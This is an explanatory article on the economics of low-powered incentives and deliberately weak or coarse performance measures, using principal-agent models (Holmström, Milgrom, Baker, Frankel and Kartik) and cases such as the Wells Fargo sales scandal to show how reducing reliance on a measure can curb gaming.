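# Why a principal may use weak, coarse or noisy performance measures to reduce gaming

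## What is a low-powered incentive, and why would anyone want a worse measure?

A low-powered incentive is a reward that changes little, or not at all, when measured performance changes. A fixed salary is the simplest example. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) observed that firms use pay for performance rather sparingly and that most employees receive fixed pay. Some employers, regulators and school systems go further by measuring people more crudely than they could, or by keeping them guessing about what will count. One reason to do either is that people who know exactly how a measure will affect them find ways to raise it without serving its purpose.

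The American bank Wells Fargo is a well-documented case of gaming. From at least 2000 until 2016 it published a "cross-sell metric", the number of accounts and products per customer household, and presented the figure to investors as proof that its sales strategy worked. Branch staff had matching sales goals, which senior managers raised nearly every year through 2013. In the statement of facts attached to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of February 2020, the bank admitted that staff had tried to meet these goals by opening accounts that customers had not asked for, sometimes with forged signatures. A new account earned sales credit only once it held a minimum deposit, so staff moved the customer's own money into it, a practice that insiders called "simulated funding". Bill-payment accounts earned credit only after a payment, so staff encouraged customers to make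 token ones. Staff called many of these practices "gaming". Between 2011 and 2016 the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300.

The bank gained almost nothing from the fake accounts. Holmström, citing a study of the scandal by Brian Tayan, puts the profit at $2.6 million, against $185 million in the first round of penalties and a much larger loss of reputation. In 2016 the bank abolished product sales goals for its branch staff. The case does not show how much the bonuses contributed, because by about 2010 many managers thought the goals were far too high to meet honestly, and many employees believed they could lose their jobs for missing them.

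In economic terms, the bank is the principal, who sets the reward, and the branch banker is the agent, whose hidden choices the reward is meant to influence. The measure is the observable quantity on which pay, a grade or a decision depends. The count of accounts was also a proxy, or stand-in, for how well the bank served its customers' needs, which it could not observe directly. Gaming means raising the measure in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the goal it stands for.

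The power of an incentive is how much the agent's reward changes when the measure rises by one unit. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, take the terms "high-powered" and "low-powered" from the economist Oliver Williamson and illustrate them with fast food. A franchisee pays the chain a royalty of at most 10% of sales and so keeps at least 90 cents of each extra dollar. The manager of a similar company-owned store typically has no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. An incentive can also be high-powered without a monetary reward. A Wells Fargo banker who expected to be dismissed for falling below a certain number of accounts had a very strong incentive to open the last few needed to reach it.

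Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, distinguish three kinds of gaming. In the first, an agent diverts effort from valuable work that is hard to measure to work that is easy to measure; they cite evidence from a British employment agency and from university teaching. In the second, he exploits the rules of classification, so that his apparent performance improves but his actual performance does not. Examples are simulated funding and the make-work jobs that some American law schools created for their own graduates to raise the employment figures in a published ranking. In the third, he distorts the timing of his choices, as salespeople do when they bring a deal forward or delay it to suit a bonus period. A remedy for one kind may not affect the others. A stricter definition of a "sale" would have stopped simulated funding, but it would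 not have helped a customer whose banker had no time to give advice.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that an indicator becomes a less reliable guide once people have a stake in its value. The natural response is to look for a better indicator, and in the simplest model of incentive pay, that response is always the right one.

### The model with one task

Suppose an agent chooses a level of effort a at a personal cost of a²/2, and each unit of effort is worth 1 to the principal. She cannot see a, but she sees the measure x = a + ε, where ε is noise from luck, the state of the market and mistakes in the records. The noise is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². She offers a linear contract, which pays a fixed sum s plus a constant rate β for each unit of x. The rate β is the power of the incentive.

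The agent dislikes risk, and a number r measures how much. If his utility from an amount of money w is −e^(−rw), and his pay is normally distributed, then he values uncertain pay at exactly its average minus r/2 times its variance. That deduction is the risk premium, the extra expected pay he needs before he will accept the uncertainty. His pay has variance β²σ², so the contract is worth to him

s + βa − a²/2 − rβ²σ²/2.

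The agent adds effort until its marginal cost, a, equals its marginal reward, β, so he chooses a = β. Noise does not appear in this condition, so at a given rate he works equally hard whether the measure is exact or noisy. The noise only makes him more expensive to hire.

The principal receives a − s − βa on average. When her payoff and his are added together, the pay cancels out, since it only moves money from one to the other. With a = β, the joint surplus is

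β − (1 + rσ²)β²/2.

The fixed sum s divides this surplus between the two of them without changing its size. The principal must offer the agent as much as he could get elsewhere and keeps the rest, so she wants the surplus to be as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives 1 − (1 + rσ²)β = 0, and therefore

β = 1/(1 + rσ²), with a surplus of 1/(2(1 + rσ²)).

Holmström gives the same formula for a general cost function, with one more term for how sharply the cost of effort rises. The more readily an agent responds to a reward, the higher the rate should be. The table applies the formula to four values of rσ², the product of the agent's risk aversion and the noise.

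| rσ² | Best rate β (also effort and expected output) | Cost of effort | Risk premium | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

With no noise, the agent bears the full consequences of his effort and the surplus is 0.5. When rσ² = 1, the surplus is 0.25. If the principal kept the full rate of 1 in the second case, output would be 1, but the principal would pay 0.5 for the effort and 0.5 for the risk, leaving no surplus.

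So the one-task model does account for low-powered incentives. At rσ² = 9, for example, the best rate is a tenth of the full one. But the principal keeps the incentive weak in order to limit the damage from a poor measure. Any reduction in σ² raises the surplus, so a principal who could get a more exact measure for free would always take it and then raise β.

The restriction to linear contracts looks arbitrary, and it affects the result. The economist James Mirrlees showed that with normally distributed noise, the principal can get as close as she likes to the surplus without noise by paying a flat wage and imposing a very harsh punishment if x falls below a very low cut-off. Such a low result is overwhelming evidence of low effort, and an agent who works properly almost never produces one. But the scheme relies on the agent choosing his effort once and then waiting for the result. A salesman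 with a monthly target can watch his total, and once he has passed the target or has no hope of reaching it, he saves the next sale for the following month. Under a linear contract, the next sale earns him the same amount whatever his total so far. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1987 that when the agent can continuously adjust his effort in this way, and has the preferences assumed above, a linear contract is optimal.

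### The informativeness principle

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, had already reached a more general result that assumes nothing about the shape of the contract. Suppose the principal already pays according to x, and a second signal y becomes available. Pay should also depend on y if and only if y provides information about what the agent did that x does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

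One of his examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it fails. The machine can also fail because of a component he doesn't control. If the owner can find out which part broke, she should pay the repairman more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control. This reduces the cost of inducing any given level of care. The same principle implies ignoring a measure that adds no information, as in burglary insurance. If a householder's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not the amount stolen, the size of the loss adds no information about those precautions. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore charge him a fixed deductible for the break-in and cover the rest of the loss.

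In Holmström's model, even a very noisy signal is worth the risk it adds, provided the principal gives it a small enough weight. The gain in incentives is roughly proportional to that weight, while the loss from added risk is proportional to its square, so the gain is larger when the weight is small. In the linear model, suppose r = 1 and a measure with variance 1 yields a surplus of 0.25. If the principal adds a second, independent measure of the same effort with variance 9, the best combination gives nine tenths of the weight to the first measure and one tenth to the second. The variance of the combined measure is 0.9, and the surplus rises slightly, to about 0.263.

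A coin toss fails the test because it contains no information about effort. If pay depends on one, the principal can replace the gamble with a certain sum that the agent likes just as well. Because he dislikes risk, that sum is smaller than the gamble's average payout, and she keeps the difference. The same argument applies to adding random noise to an exact measure, since the noise adds a gamble to the agent's pay. Reporting the measure only in bands is no better, because it discards information she could have used.

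The informativeness principle has some qualifications. Holmström notes that random pay can be worthwhile if the agent's attitude to risk depends on how hard he works. He also warns, in the 1979 paper, that an informative signal may be useless to a principal who has limited herself to a simple class of contracts, such as linear ones. The principle also assumes that the signal is free. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, point out that it shows that precision has benefits but not how large they are, which makes them hard to weigh against the costs. Many crude measures exist simply because better ones are expensive, but that has nothing to do with gaming and doesn't explain why a principal would decline a better measure that was free.

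A worse measure or a weaker incentive can therefore help against gaming only if some assumption in this picture does not hold, and there are three main candidates.

The agent in the model has only one activity, so anything he does to raise x benefits the principal. If he has two activities and the principal measures only one, a higher rate on the measured activity can draw his effort away from the other.

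The agent also cannot fake the measure, since x rises only with real effort or luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom note in a footnote that if he can manipulate x by wasting some resources, the best commission rate is lower even without noise. With a suitable cost of manipulation, they add, the rates are exactly the same as in the model with noise. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a low rate alone whether the employer is worried about luck or manipulation.

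The last assumption is commitment, meaning that the principal can promise any contract and will keep to it even when a different rule would later suit her better. In the 1979 paper, Holmström suggests that firms honour even their unwritten rules about pay because they care about their reputation in the labour market, which is plausible for a large employer but less so for a one-off buyer. A principal who can commit to any contract can promise to put little weight on a good measure, so she does not need a bad one. Extra activities and faking can explain why she would want a low β, but explaining why she would want a poor measure usually requires assuming that she could not keep such a promise or that she can use only simple contracts.

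### Four devices

A principal can make a measure matter less or reveal less in several ways, and people who recommend "softer" targets often don't say which they mean. Suppose a bank pays a bonus for each account a banker opens. It could cut the bonus from ten dollars an account to two. This down-weighting makes β smaller, but the count stays exact and everyone knows the rule. Or the bank could keep the stakes and coarsen the measure, so that head office learns only whether a banker reached a target. Head office then can't see differences between bankers on the same side of the target, and the account that reaches it may be worth more to the banker than before.

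The bank could also add noise to the measure by replacing the count with an estimate from a small customer survey, so that the score depends partly on which customers happen to answer. Finally, it could make the scheme opaque by counting accurately but leaving its bankers uncertain whether the annual review will give more weight to new accounts or to customers' use of existing ones.

Noise and opacity are easily confused because both make pay less predictable. In the linear model, extra noise with variance τ² adds β²τ² to the variance of the agent's pay whatever he does. If the rate itself is uncertain, with variance v, the variance of his pay includes a term a²v, where a is his effort on that activity. He can reduce this risk by changing his effort, and if the weights on two activities are randomised, he has a reason to divide his effort more evenly between them. Ederer and colleagues quote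 a 2004 article by Bevan and Hood that called for more "randomness" in the assessment of English hospitals. The article compared this to an examination with unseen questions, where the safest course for a student is to cover the whole syllabus. Unseen questions are an example of opacity rather than noise, since adding random marks to each script would give the student no reason to study more widely.

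## Why can paying less for a measured result leave the principal better off?

Paying the agent less for a measured result can stop him from neglecting useful work that the measure misses. It can also reduce the effort he wastes on faking. These two effects need separate models.

### Competition for the agent's time

Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with the American dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the basic skills tested, and preferred a fixed wage. The one-task model can't settle this dispute because it gives the teacher no other task to neglect.

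Their own model changes two assumptions. The agent now divides his time among several tasks, and an hour on one tires him exactly as much as an hour on another. He is also content to work up to a certain number of hours for his wage alone, and because he doesn't mind how he spends those hours, he follows the principal's wishes.

Suppose a job has two tasks and its value is the product of the hours the agent spends on each, so neither task has value without the other. The agent is content to work 10 hours in total, and his disutility from working T hours is (T − 10)²/2. The principal can measure the hours on the first task exactly but has no measure of the second. If she pays a fixed wage and asks for an even split, he spends five hours on each task and the job is worth 5 × 5 = 25.

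Now she adds a bonus for the first task. Both tasks are equally tiring, but only hours on the first earn him the bonus. He therefore moves all his hours to the first task, however small the bonus, and the job is worth 10 × 0 = 0. At a rate of 1 per hour he also works an eleventh hour, at a cost to himself of 0.5, but the job is still worth nothing.

The best contract therefore ties no pay to a perfectly exact measure, even though the best contract in the one-task model would pay the full rate for it. The result is the same when the agent is indifferent to risk, so risk does not explain it.

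Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general result for a contractor who is remodelling a house. The owner can observe whether he finishes on time, but she can't measure his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. Among linear contracts, a fixed wage is best under these conditions:

- The unmeasured work is essential, so the job is worth nothing without it.
- The owner has no measure of that work, even a noisy one.
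- The contractor's hours are fully interchangeable between the two kinds of work.
- He is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the owner asks.

A penalty on the measured task would be no better than a bonus, because the agent would then neglect that task and work fewer hours overall.

They use this result to explain why home-remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, although delays are common and such rewards are normal in commercial construction. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check quality, and a bonus for speed is less likely to reduce it. A rival explanation they mention is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would make a completion date meaningless.

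The collapse from 25 to 0 depends on the hours being perfectly interchangeable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive a formula for the more ordinary case in which the tasks compete only partly. If the measure is exact, the best rate on the measured task is

β = B₁ − cB₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and c is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. In other words, the principal should pay for the measured work only what it is worth after she subtracts the value of the work it pushes out. If both kinds of effort are worth 1 and the tasks don't compete, the best rate is 1. If each unit displaces half a unit of the other, it is 0.5. If the unmeasured work is also twice as valuable, it is 0.

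If displacement is greater still, the formula gives a negative rate, which would mean paying the agent to do less of something useful. In practice, an agent can usually lower his score without effort, so a principal who tried this would get low scores and no benefit, and she does better to pay no bonus.

The tasks may also help each other. A teacher who has drilled grammar may find it easier to teach essay writing afterwards, in which case c is negative. At c = −0.5 the best rate is 1.5, more than the measured work is worth by itself, because a bonus for grammar also produces better essays. So opponents and supporters of test-based pay could accept the same model but disagree about the sign of c. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that teaching one skill has to lower the teacher's own cost of teaching the other. Two skills may be more valuable to a student together than separately, but that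 alone doesn't lead a teacher who earns a bonus for one to teach the other.

When the principal can measure both tasks and the agent's hours are fully interchangeable between them, an hour must earn him the same on each task, or he will abandon the one that pays less. Economists call this the equal compensation principle. It explains how a poor measure of one task can weaken the incentive on another. If the measure of quality is noisy, a high reward for quality exposes the agent to a lot of risk, so the principal keeps that reward low. She must then keep the reward for quantity equally low, however well she can measure quantity.

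Prendergast (1999), a survey of research on incentives in firms, predicted that explicit performance pay would be absent from jobs in which people can easily shift their effort, which include most complex jobs. The survey also noted that empirical studies had already found workers shifting effort in this way.

### Faking

In the two-task model, a higher score always reflects more work on the measured task, but in practice some agents can raise the score without doing that work. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes how the American retailer Sears paid mechanics in its auto-repair shops according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need. California officials prepared to close the shops statewide, and Sears abolished the commission in 1992.

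To represent faking, let the measure be

x = a + g + ε,

where a is productive effort, g is gaming and ε is noise as before. Productive effort costs the agent a²/2 and is worth 1 per unit to the principal. Gaming costs him g²/(2γ), where a larger γ means that gaming is easier, and each unit does the principal harm h. She pays a fixed sum plus β for each unit of x.

The agent adds productive effort until its marginal cost, a, equals β. He adds gaming until its marginal cost, g/γ, equals β. So

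a = β and g = γβ.

The joint surplus is the value of the work, minus the harm from gaming, the agent's two costs and the risk premium:

(1 − hγ)β − (1 + γ + rσ²)β²/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = (1 − hγ)/(1 + γ + rσ²).

If hγ is 1 or more, the best rate is zero, because each unit of honest work that a bonus produces comes with γ units of gaming, and the harm from that gaming at least cancels the value of the work. When h = 0, γ adds to the denominator just as rσ² does.

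The table takes γ = 1 and r = 0, so that gaming is as easy as working and risk doesn't matter.

| Rate β | Productive effort | Gaming | Agent's total cost | Surplus if h = 0 | Surplus if h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | −0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

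At full power, the agent produces work worth 1, but working and gaming each cost the agent 0.5, so the surplus is 0. Half power gives a surplus of 0.25, the most the principal can get. With h = 0.5, the best rate falls to 0.25, and a half-power bonus is no better than no bonus.

The principal pays for gaming even when h = 0, because the agent won't accept the job unless his total pay covers his total costs, including the effort of faking. Holmström describes the principal in a similar case as compensating the agent for worthless performance.

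Lowering the bonus rate β can leave the principal better off because it cuts work and gaming together when the last units cost more than they bring in. Gaming is always γ times productive effort in this model, so a lower rate doesn't change the fake share of the score, which is half at every positive rate when γ = 1. Near β = 1, a small increase in the rate adds work that is worth about as much as it costs, plus gaming that is pure waste. Near β = 0, the first units of both cost almost nothing and the work is still worth 1 per unit, so some bonus is worthwhile unless gaming does serious harm.

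The ratio is constant because of the cost functions. Many people won't cheat for a trivial reward, because they fear detection or think it wrong. Suppose each unit of gaming costs the agent an extra 0.5 in risk or guilt, with γ = 1 and h = 0 as before. He doesn't game at all until β passes 0.5. At full power he works 1 and games 0.5, for a surplus of 0.125. At half power he works 0.5 and doesn't game, and the surplus is 0.375. The best rate is exactly 0.5, the highest at which he doesn't game. Under these costs, lower power does reduce the share of the score that comes from gaming. The principal may also learn more from the score, a benefit separate from the saving in wasted effort.

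Audits can reduce gaming by making it more costly. In the original model, audits that made gaming four times as costly would reduce γ from 1 to 0.25. The best rate would rise to 0.8 and the surplus to 0.4, before subtracting the cost of the audits. The same audits would not stop a teacher from neglecting essay lessons to concentrate on grammar, because there is no deception to detect.

### Baker's general model

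In the economist George Baker's model, a measure can miss valuable activities, count worthless ones, or give activities the wrong relative weights. In the 1992 version, the agent learns something about his circumstances before he acts. For example, a salesman may know which customers would benefit from a product but earn the same commission on every sale. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that this model is mathematically the same as one with several tasks, since selling to each kind of customer can count as a separate task.

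Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes any performance measure by two numbers, one for distortion and one for risk. To see how they work, suppose the agent has two activities, a₁ and a₂, with separate costs a₁²/2 and a₂²/2. Their value to the principal is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, and the measure is m₁a₁ + m₂a₂ + ε. At rate β, the agent chooses a₁ = βm₁ and a₂ = βm₂. The surplus is therefore

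β(f₁m₁ + f₂m₂) − β²(m₁² + m₂² + rσ²)/2,

and the best rate is

β = f·m/(|m|² + rσ²).

Here f·m means f₁m₁ + f₂m₂, and |m|² means m₁² + m₂². If the formula gives a negative number, the principal should pay no bonus, as in the faking model.

If the pairs f = (f₁, f₂) and m = (m₁, m₂) are drawn as arrows on a grid, f points towards the mix of activities the principal wants, and m towards the mix a bonus will produce. Changing β makes the agent do more or less of everything in that mix, but doesn't change the proportions. The angle θ between f and m represents the distortion. Without noise, the best rate is (|f|/|m|)cos θ, where |f| and |m| are the lengths of the arrows. For angles of up to 90°, the largest surplus is cos²θ times what the principal could obtain if she could see and direct the agent's effort.

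Gibbons presents the model without risk and separates the effect of alignment, which depends on the angle, from the effect of scaling, which depends on the lengths. The table shows both effects with no noise.

| Value f | Measure m | Description | Angle | Best rate | Surplus | Surplus with direct control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | counts both useful activities correctly | 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
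| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | the same, in smaller units | 0° | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | misses one useful activity | 45° | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | counts a worthless activity | 45° | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | counts only a worthless activity | 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

When a measure uses smaller units, the best rate per unit is lower but the agent works just as hard, so a low rate alone is poor evidence of a weak incentive. The third and fourth rows have the same angle, and in each the principal obtains half of what direct control would give her. Yet she should cut the rate only when the measure counts worthless activity. When it misses something useful, the full rate is still best, because the agent's effort costs are separate and work on the measured activity doesn't displace work on the other. Gibbons warns that this version of the model leaves out competition for the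 agent's attention. An incomplete measure therefore justifies weak incentives only if the missing activity competes with the measured one.

The faking model with γ = 1 is the case f = (1, −h) and m = (1, 1). The arrows are 45° apart when h = 0 and about 72° apart when h = 0.5. When h = 1, they are at right angles and the best rate reaches zero.

In Baker's approach, how well a measure works for incentives depends on whether the manager's own actions move the measure and the goal in the same proportions. A high correlation between the two doesn't establish that. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price, which may move closely together because booms and recessions affect both. But earnings reflect only short-run decisions, while the share price also reflects long-run ones, so a bonus on earnings can still lead managers to neglect the long run.

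Gibbons's conclusion that alignment matters more than noise holds up to a point. Suppose the principal values both activities equally, so that f = (1, 1), and can use either an exact measure of one activity or a noisy measure of both. The exact measure gives a surplus of 0.5, and the noisy one gives 2/(2 + rσ²). The noisy measure is better if rσ² is below 2. Above that, the exact measure is better despite its distortion, because the agent would demand too much pay for bearing the noisy measure's risk.

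### When lower power wastes effort

An obvious objection to weak incentives is that people will do less work. In the faking model they certainly do, since a = β. The loss from choosing a rate other than the best one, β*, is

(1 + γ + rσ²)(β − β*)²/2,

so it is as costly to set the rate 0.2 too low as to set it 0.2 too high. Where gaming is impossible and the measure is exact, β* is 1, and cutting the rate to 0.5 reduces the surplus from 0.5 to 0.375. A principal who weakens incentives as a general precaution, without any particular reason to fear gaming or neglect, can expect a loss of this kind.

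Gibbons cites a firm that installs car windshields as a case where strong incentives worked. Edward Lazear found that output rose when the firm switched from fixed salaries to piece rates, partly because workers worked harder and partly because the new scheme attracted and kept more productive workers. Gibbons regards the case as an exception because installing a windshield is a narrow job that a manager can easily monitor.

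A fixed wage can also be the wrong choice in the example with ten willing hours. If the value of the job were the sum of the hours on the two tasks rather than their product, the agent could abandon the second task without doing any damage. A bonus of 1 per hour on the first task would then produce 11 hours of work worth 11, at an extra cost of 0.5, while a fixed wage would produce 10. A fixed wage would also achieve nothing with an agent who did no work without a bonus. The argument for a fixed wage is strongest when people already want to do a reasonable job and neglecting one part of the work ruins the rest.

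Employees may work hard even when bonuses are low, because a firm has other ways to motivate them. Many employers pay a fixed salary and dismiss only those whose work a supervisor considers unsatisfactory. *Low-powered incentives*, a theoretical study, finds that this arrangement can be fully efficient where the work is simple, and that it also works surprisingly well where workers depend heavily on one another and differ in ways the employer cannot observe.

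Holmström adds that people work to impress those who control their promotion, sometimes hard enough to make bonuses unnecessary. But these career incentives can distort effort in the same way as a bonus if superiors notice some kinds of work more than others. A school that pays no bonus for test scores but uses them to decide which teachers to promote still gives teachers a strong incentive to raise scores. Holmström suggests that employers may deliberately promote by seniority to weaken such incentives when they are too strong or encourage short-sighted behaviour.

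### Alternatives to a weaker bonus

A weak incentive protects the neglected task but reduces effort on the measured one. Several other changes to the job can protect the neglected task with less loss of effort.

One option is to split the job between workers. Suppose two identical workers will each willingly work 10 hours, and the value of their output is the product of the total hours spent on each of two tasks. If both have mixed jobs and fixed wages, they can put 10 hours into each task, for a value of 100. Suppose the principal instead gives the measured task to one worker and the unmeasured task to the other, and forbids them to swap. She can safely pay the first worker a bonus because he has no other task to neglect. With the other worker putting in 10 hours, each hour on the measured task is worth 10, so she sets the bonus at 10 an hour. The first worker then works 20 hours at an extra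 cost of 50, and the output is worth 20 × 10 = 200. The surplus rises from 100 to 150, and the exact measure is useful again.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more general version with many small tasks. The principal should give one worker all the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other all the easiest, even if the workers are identical. She should pay the worker with the easily measured tasks at a higher rate and expect more effort from him. Each task should have only one person responsible for it, since two people would both bear the risk in the same noisy measure. Holmström applies the idea to schools, where specialist teachers could take charge of social and other "soft" skills without answering for narrow test results.

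Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely a principal can divide up work. For example, when someone makes an object, it is hard to assign speed to one person and care to another. Corts (2007) argues instead for making teams jointly accountable in some firms. This exposes each worker to more risk, but it also gives the manager a richer set of performance measures, which can ease the multitask problem. A firm may therefore prefer teams even when it could measure each worker separately.

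The principal can also restrict what else the agent does with his time. Suppose an employee's work earns his employer $10 an hour, and he has a private business that is worth 12t − t² dollars to him if he spends t hours a week on it. He adds hours to the business until the next one would earn him no more than his commission. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, his total hours depend only on the commission, so each hour he spends on the business is one less hour of work for the employer.

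At a commission of $9 an hour, he spends 1.5 hours on the business. This is worth $15.75 to him and costs the employer $15 of output, so the employer should allow it and pay him a slightly lower salary. At a commission of $4, he spends 4 hours on it, gaining $32 while the employer loses $40. The employer should now ban it, even though the business is just as profitable as before. The weaker the commission, the more such activities the employer should forbid. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure, and they expect people who work from home to have stronger performance pay than people in the office.

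Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found a pattern of this kind among electronics manufacturers in the 1980s. Independent sales representatives earned only commission and could sell other firms' products, while employed salespeople earned fixed wages and could not. The difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor that a firm would use employees. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't show which part is right, because Holmstrom and Milgrom can explain it in two ways. An employer may find it easier to forbid outside work by employees, or she may want to own the customer goodwill that the salesperson builds.

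The same reasoning about ownership explains why fast-food franchisees keep a large share of sales while managers of company-owned stores don't get large commissions. A franchisee owns the long-term value of his outlet, so he already has a strong reason to look after it, and without a large share of sales he would put too little effort into selling. A manager doesn't own that value, so a large commission would lead him to neglect it.

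A better measure of the neglected task has more direct benefits. In the example with one worker and a product of hours, suppose the principal acquires a noisy measure of the second task with variance 2, and the agent's risk aversion r is 1. The equal compensation principle requires the same rate on both tasks, and the best rate is 2. The agent then works 12 hours, six on each task, and the job is worth 36. The extra hours cost him 2 and the risk premium is 4, so the surplus is 30, compared with 25 under a fixed wage. If the second measure were exact, the best rate would be 10 and the surplus 50. Improving the weaker measure lets the principal raise both rates, while improving the stronger one has no effect as long as the other task has no measure.

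The better measure may be a supervisor's opinion. Gibbons describes Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer famous for its piece rates, where about half of a worker's pay is a bonus based on the supervisor's assessment of cooperation, innovation and dependability. A court can't enforce a promise to reward such qualities fairly, so the arrangement depends on the firm's concern for its reputation.

A principal who can't measure the neglected task may still be able to hire someone who cares about it. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned agents*, shows that a firm can do best by choosing managers whose own preferences are biased towards the poorly measured part of the job. It can then tie their pay strongly to the well-measured part, because they care too much about the rest to neglect it. This could explain why some companies that say they have environmental and social goals choose a chief executive who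 is personally committed to those goals, but tie little of the executive's pay to them.

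## Why can relying less on a measure make it more accurate?

A bank uses a credit score to predict whether an applicant will repay, and a college uses a test result to judge how well prepared a student is. Unlike an employer who pays a bonus to change how people work, these principals gain nothing from a higher score as such. They want to make the right decision about each agent. But the more their decisions depend on the score, the more effort agents put into raising it, and the less the principals can learn from it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) shows that a principal can make better decisions by committing in advance to rely on the score less than the data seem to justify.

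### Why unequal gaming destroys information

Suppose each agent has a trait η that the principal wants to know, such as a website's relevance to a search or a student's preparation for college. She sees only a measure x, and she applies a linear rule

y = βx + β₀,

where y is her decision, for example a search ranking or the size of a scholarship. She wants y to be as close as possible to η, and her loss is the squared error (y − η)². The weight β is again the power of the incentive.

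Every agent wants a high y. If he does nothing, his measure equals η. Raising it by g costs him g²/(2mγ), where γ is his own gaming ability and m reflects how easily anyone can manipulate data of this kind. He adds gaming until its marginal cost, g/(mγ), equals β, so the principal sees

x = η + mβγ.

Gaming ability can stand for several things, including skill at search engine optimisation, money for a tutor and willingness to buy fake reviews.

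If everyone had the same γ, gaming would not affect the accuracy of her decisions. Suppose two students would score 60 and 70 on a test without coaching. If coaching adds 10 points to both, the college sees 70 and 80 and can subtract 10 from each to recover the original scores. The students have wasted time and money, but the college decides as well as before. If coaching instead adds 20 points for the weaker student and none for the stronger one, the college sees 80 and 70 and ranks them in the wrong order. It cannot correct this by subtraction, because a student who scores 80 may have gained 20 points from coaching or none.

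Now suppose the college gives the test half as much weight. Coaching brings half the reward, so in this model it adds 10 points rather than 20, and the two scores are equal. At a quarter of the original weight, the scores are 65 and 70, which is the right order. The same test gives more accurate results because less depends on them.

A lower β reduces only the gaming because the trait η, unlike honest work in the earlier model of faking, doesn't depend on the reward.

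Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel introduced this framework in 1996. In their study, a firm that gives a worker stronger incentives learns less about how well he suits the job, because its information passes through a supervisor who has favourites. In a 2019 paper, Frankel and Kartik derived a more general result about what they call "muddled information". As they summarise it in slides for a later talk, higher stakes leave an observer with less information about the trait she cares about, because high scores increasingly mix agents who have a lot of the trait with agents who are good at gaming. Their later model lets the observer choose a rule, which the 2019 paper does not, so it can show what she should do about the problem.

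### A worked example

Let η and γ each have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, with no correlation between them, and let m = 1. The zero means simplify the arithmetic without affecting the result, since β₀ can absorb any average. The error in the principal's decision is then

y − η = β(η + βγ) − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η,

and its expected square is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences between agents. The second is the error from gaming. It contains the fourth power of β because agents game in proportion to β, her decision multiplies that gaming by β again, and the resulting error is then squared.

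A naive principal gathers data before anyone has a reason to game. The measure x then equals the trait η, so regressing the trait on the measure gives a weight of 1, which she adopts. Once agents start gaming, her expected error is 0 + 1 = 1. Her error would be the same if she ignored the data and treated everyone as average.

The principal notices that the rule has stopped working and runs the regression again. Half of the variance in x now comes from gaming, so the regression gives a weight of 0.5. When she adopts that weight, agents game less, x becomes more informative, and the next regression gives 0.8. The following ones give about 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight settles at about 0.68. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point, because a regression on data generated under this rule gives the same rule again. In this example, the weight β solves β = 1/(1 + β²), and the error is 0.318.

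At the fixed point, no other weight fits the current data better, but the principal can reduce the error further by accounting for how β affects gaming. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives 2β³ + β = 1, so the best weight is about 0.59 and the error falls to 0.289. A regression on the data that this rule produces would give a weight of about 0.74.

Dividing the error into two parts helps explain why the lower weight is better. Information loss is the error that would remain if the principal made the best linear use of the data she has. Misallocation loss is the extra error from using any other weight.

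| Weight β | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total error | Weight a regression would recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the data) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.113 | 0.313 | 0.8 |
| 0.59 (best rule) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.68 |
| 1 (naive rule) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

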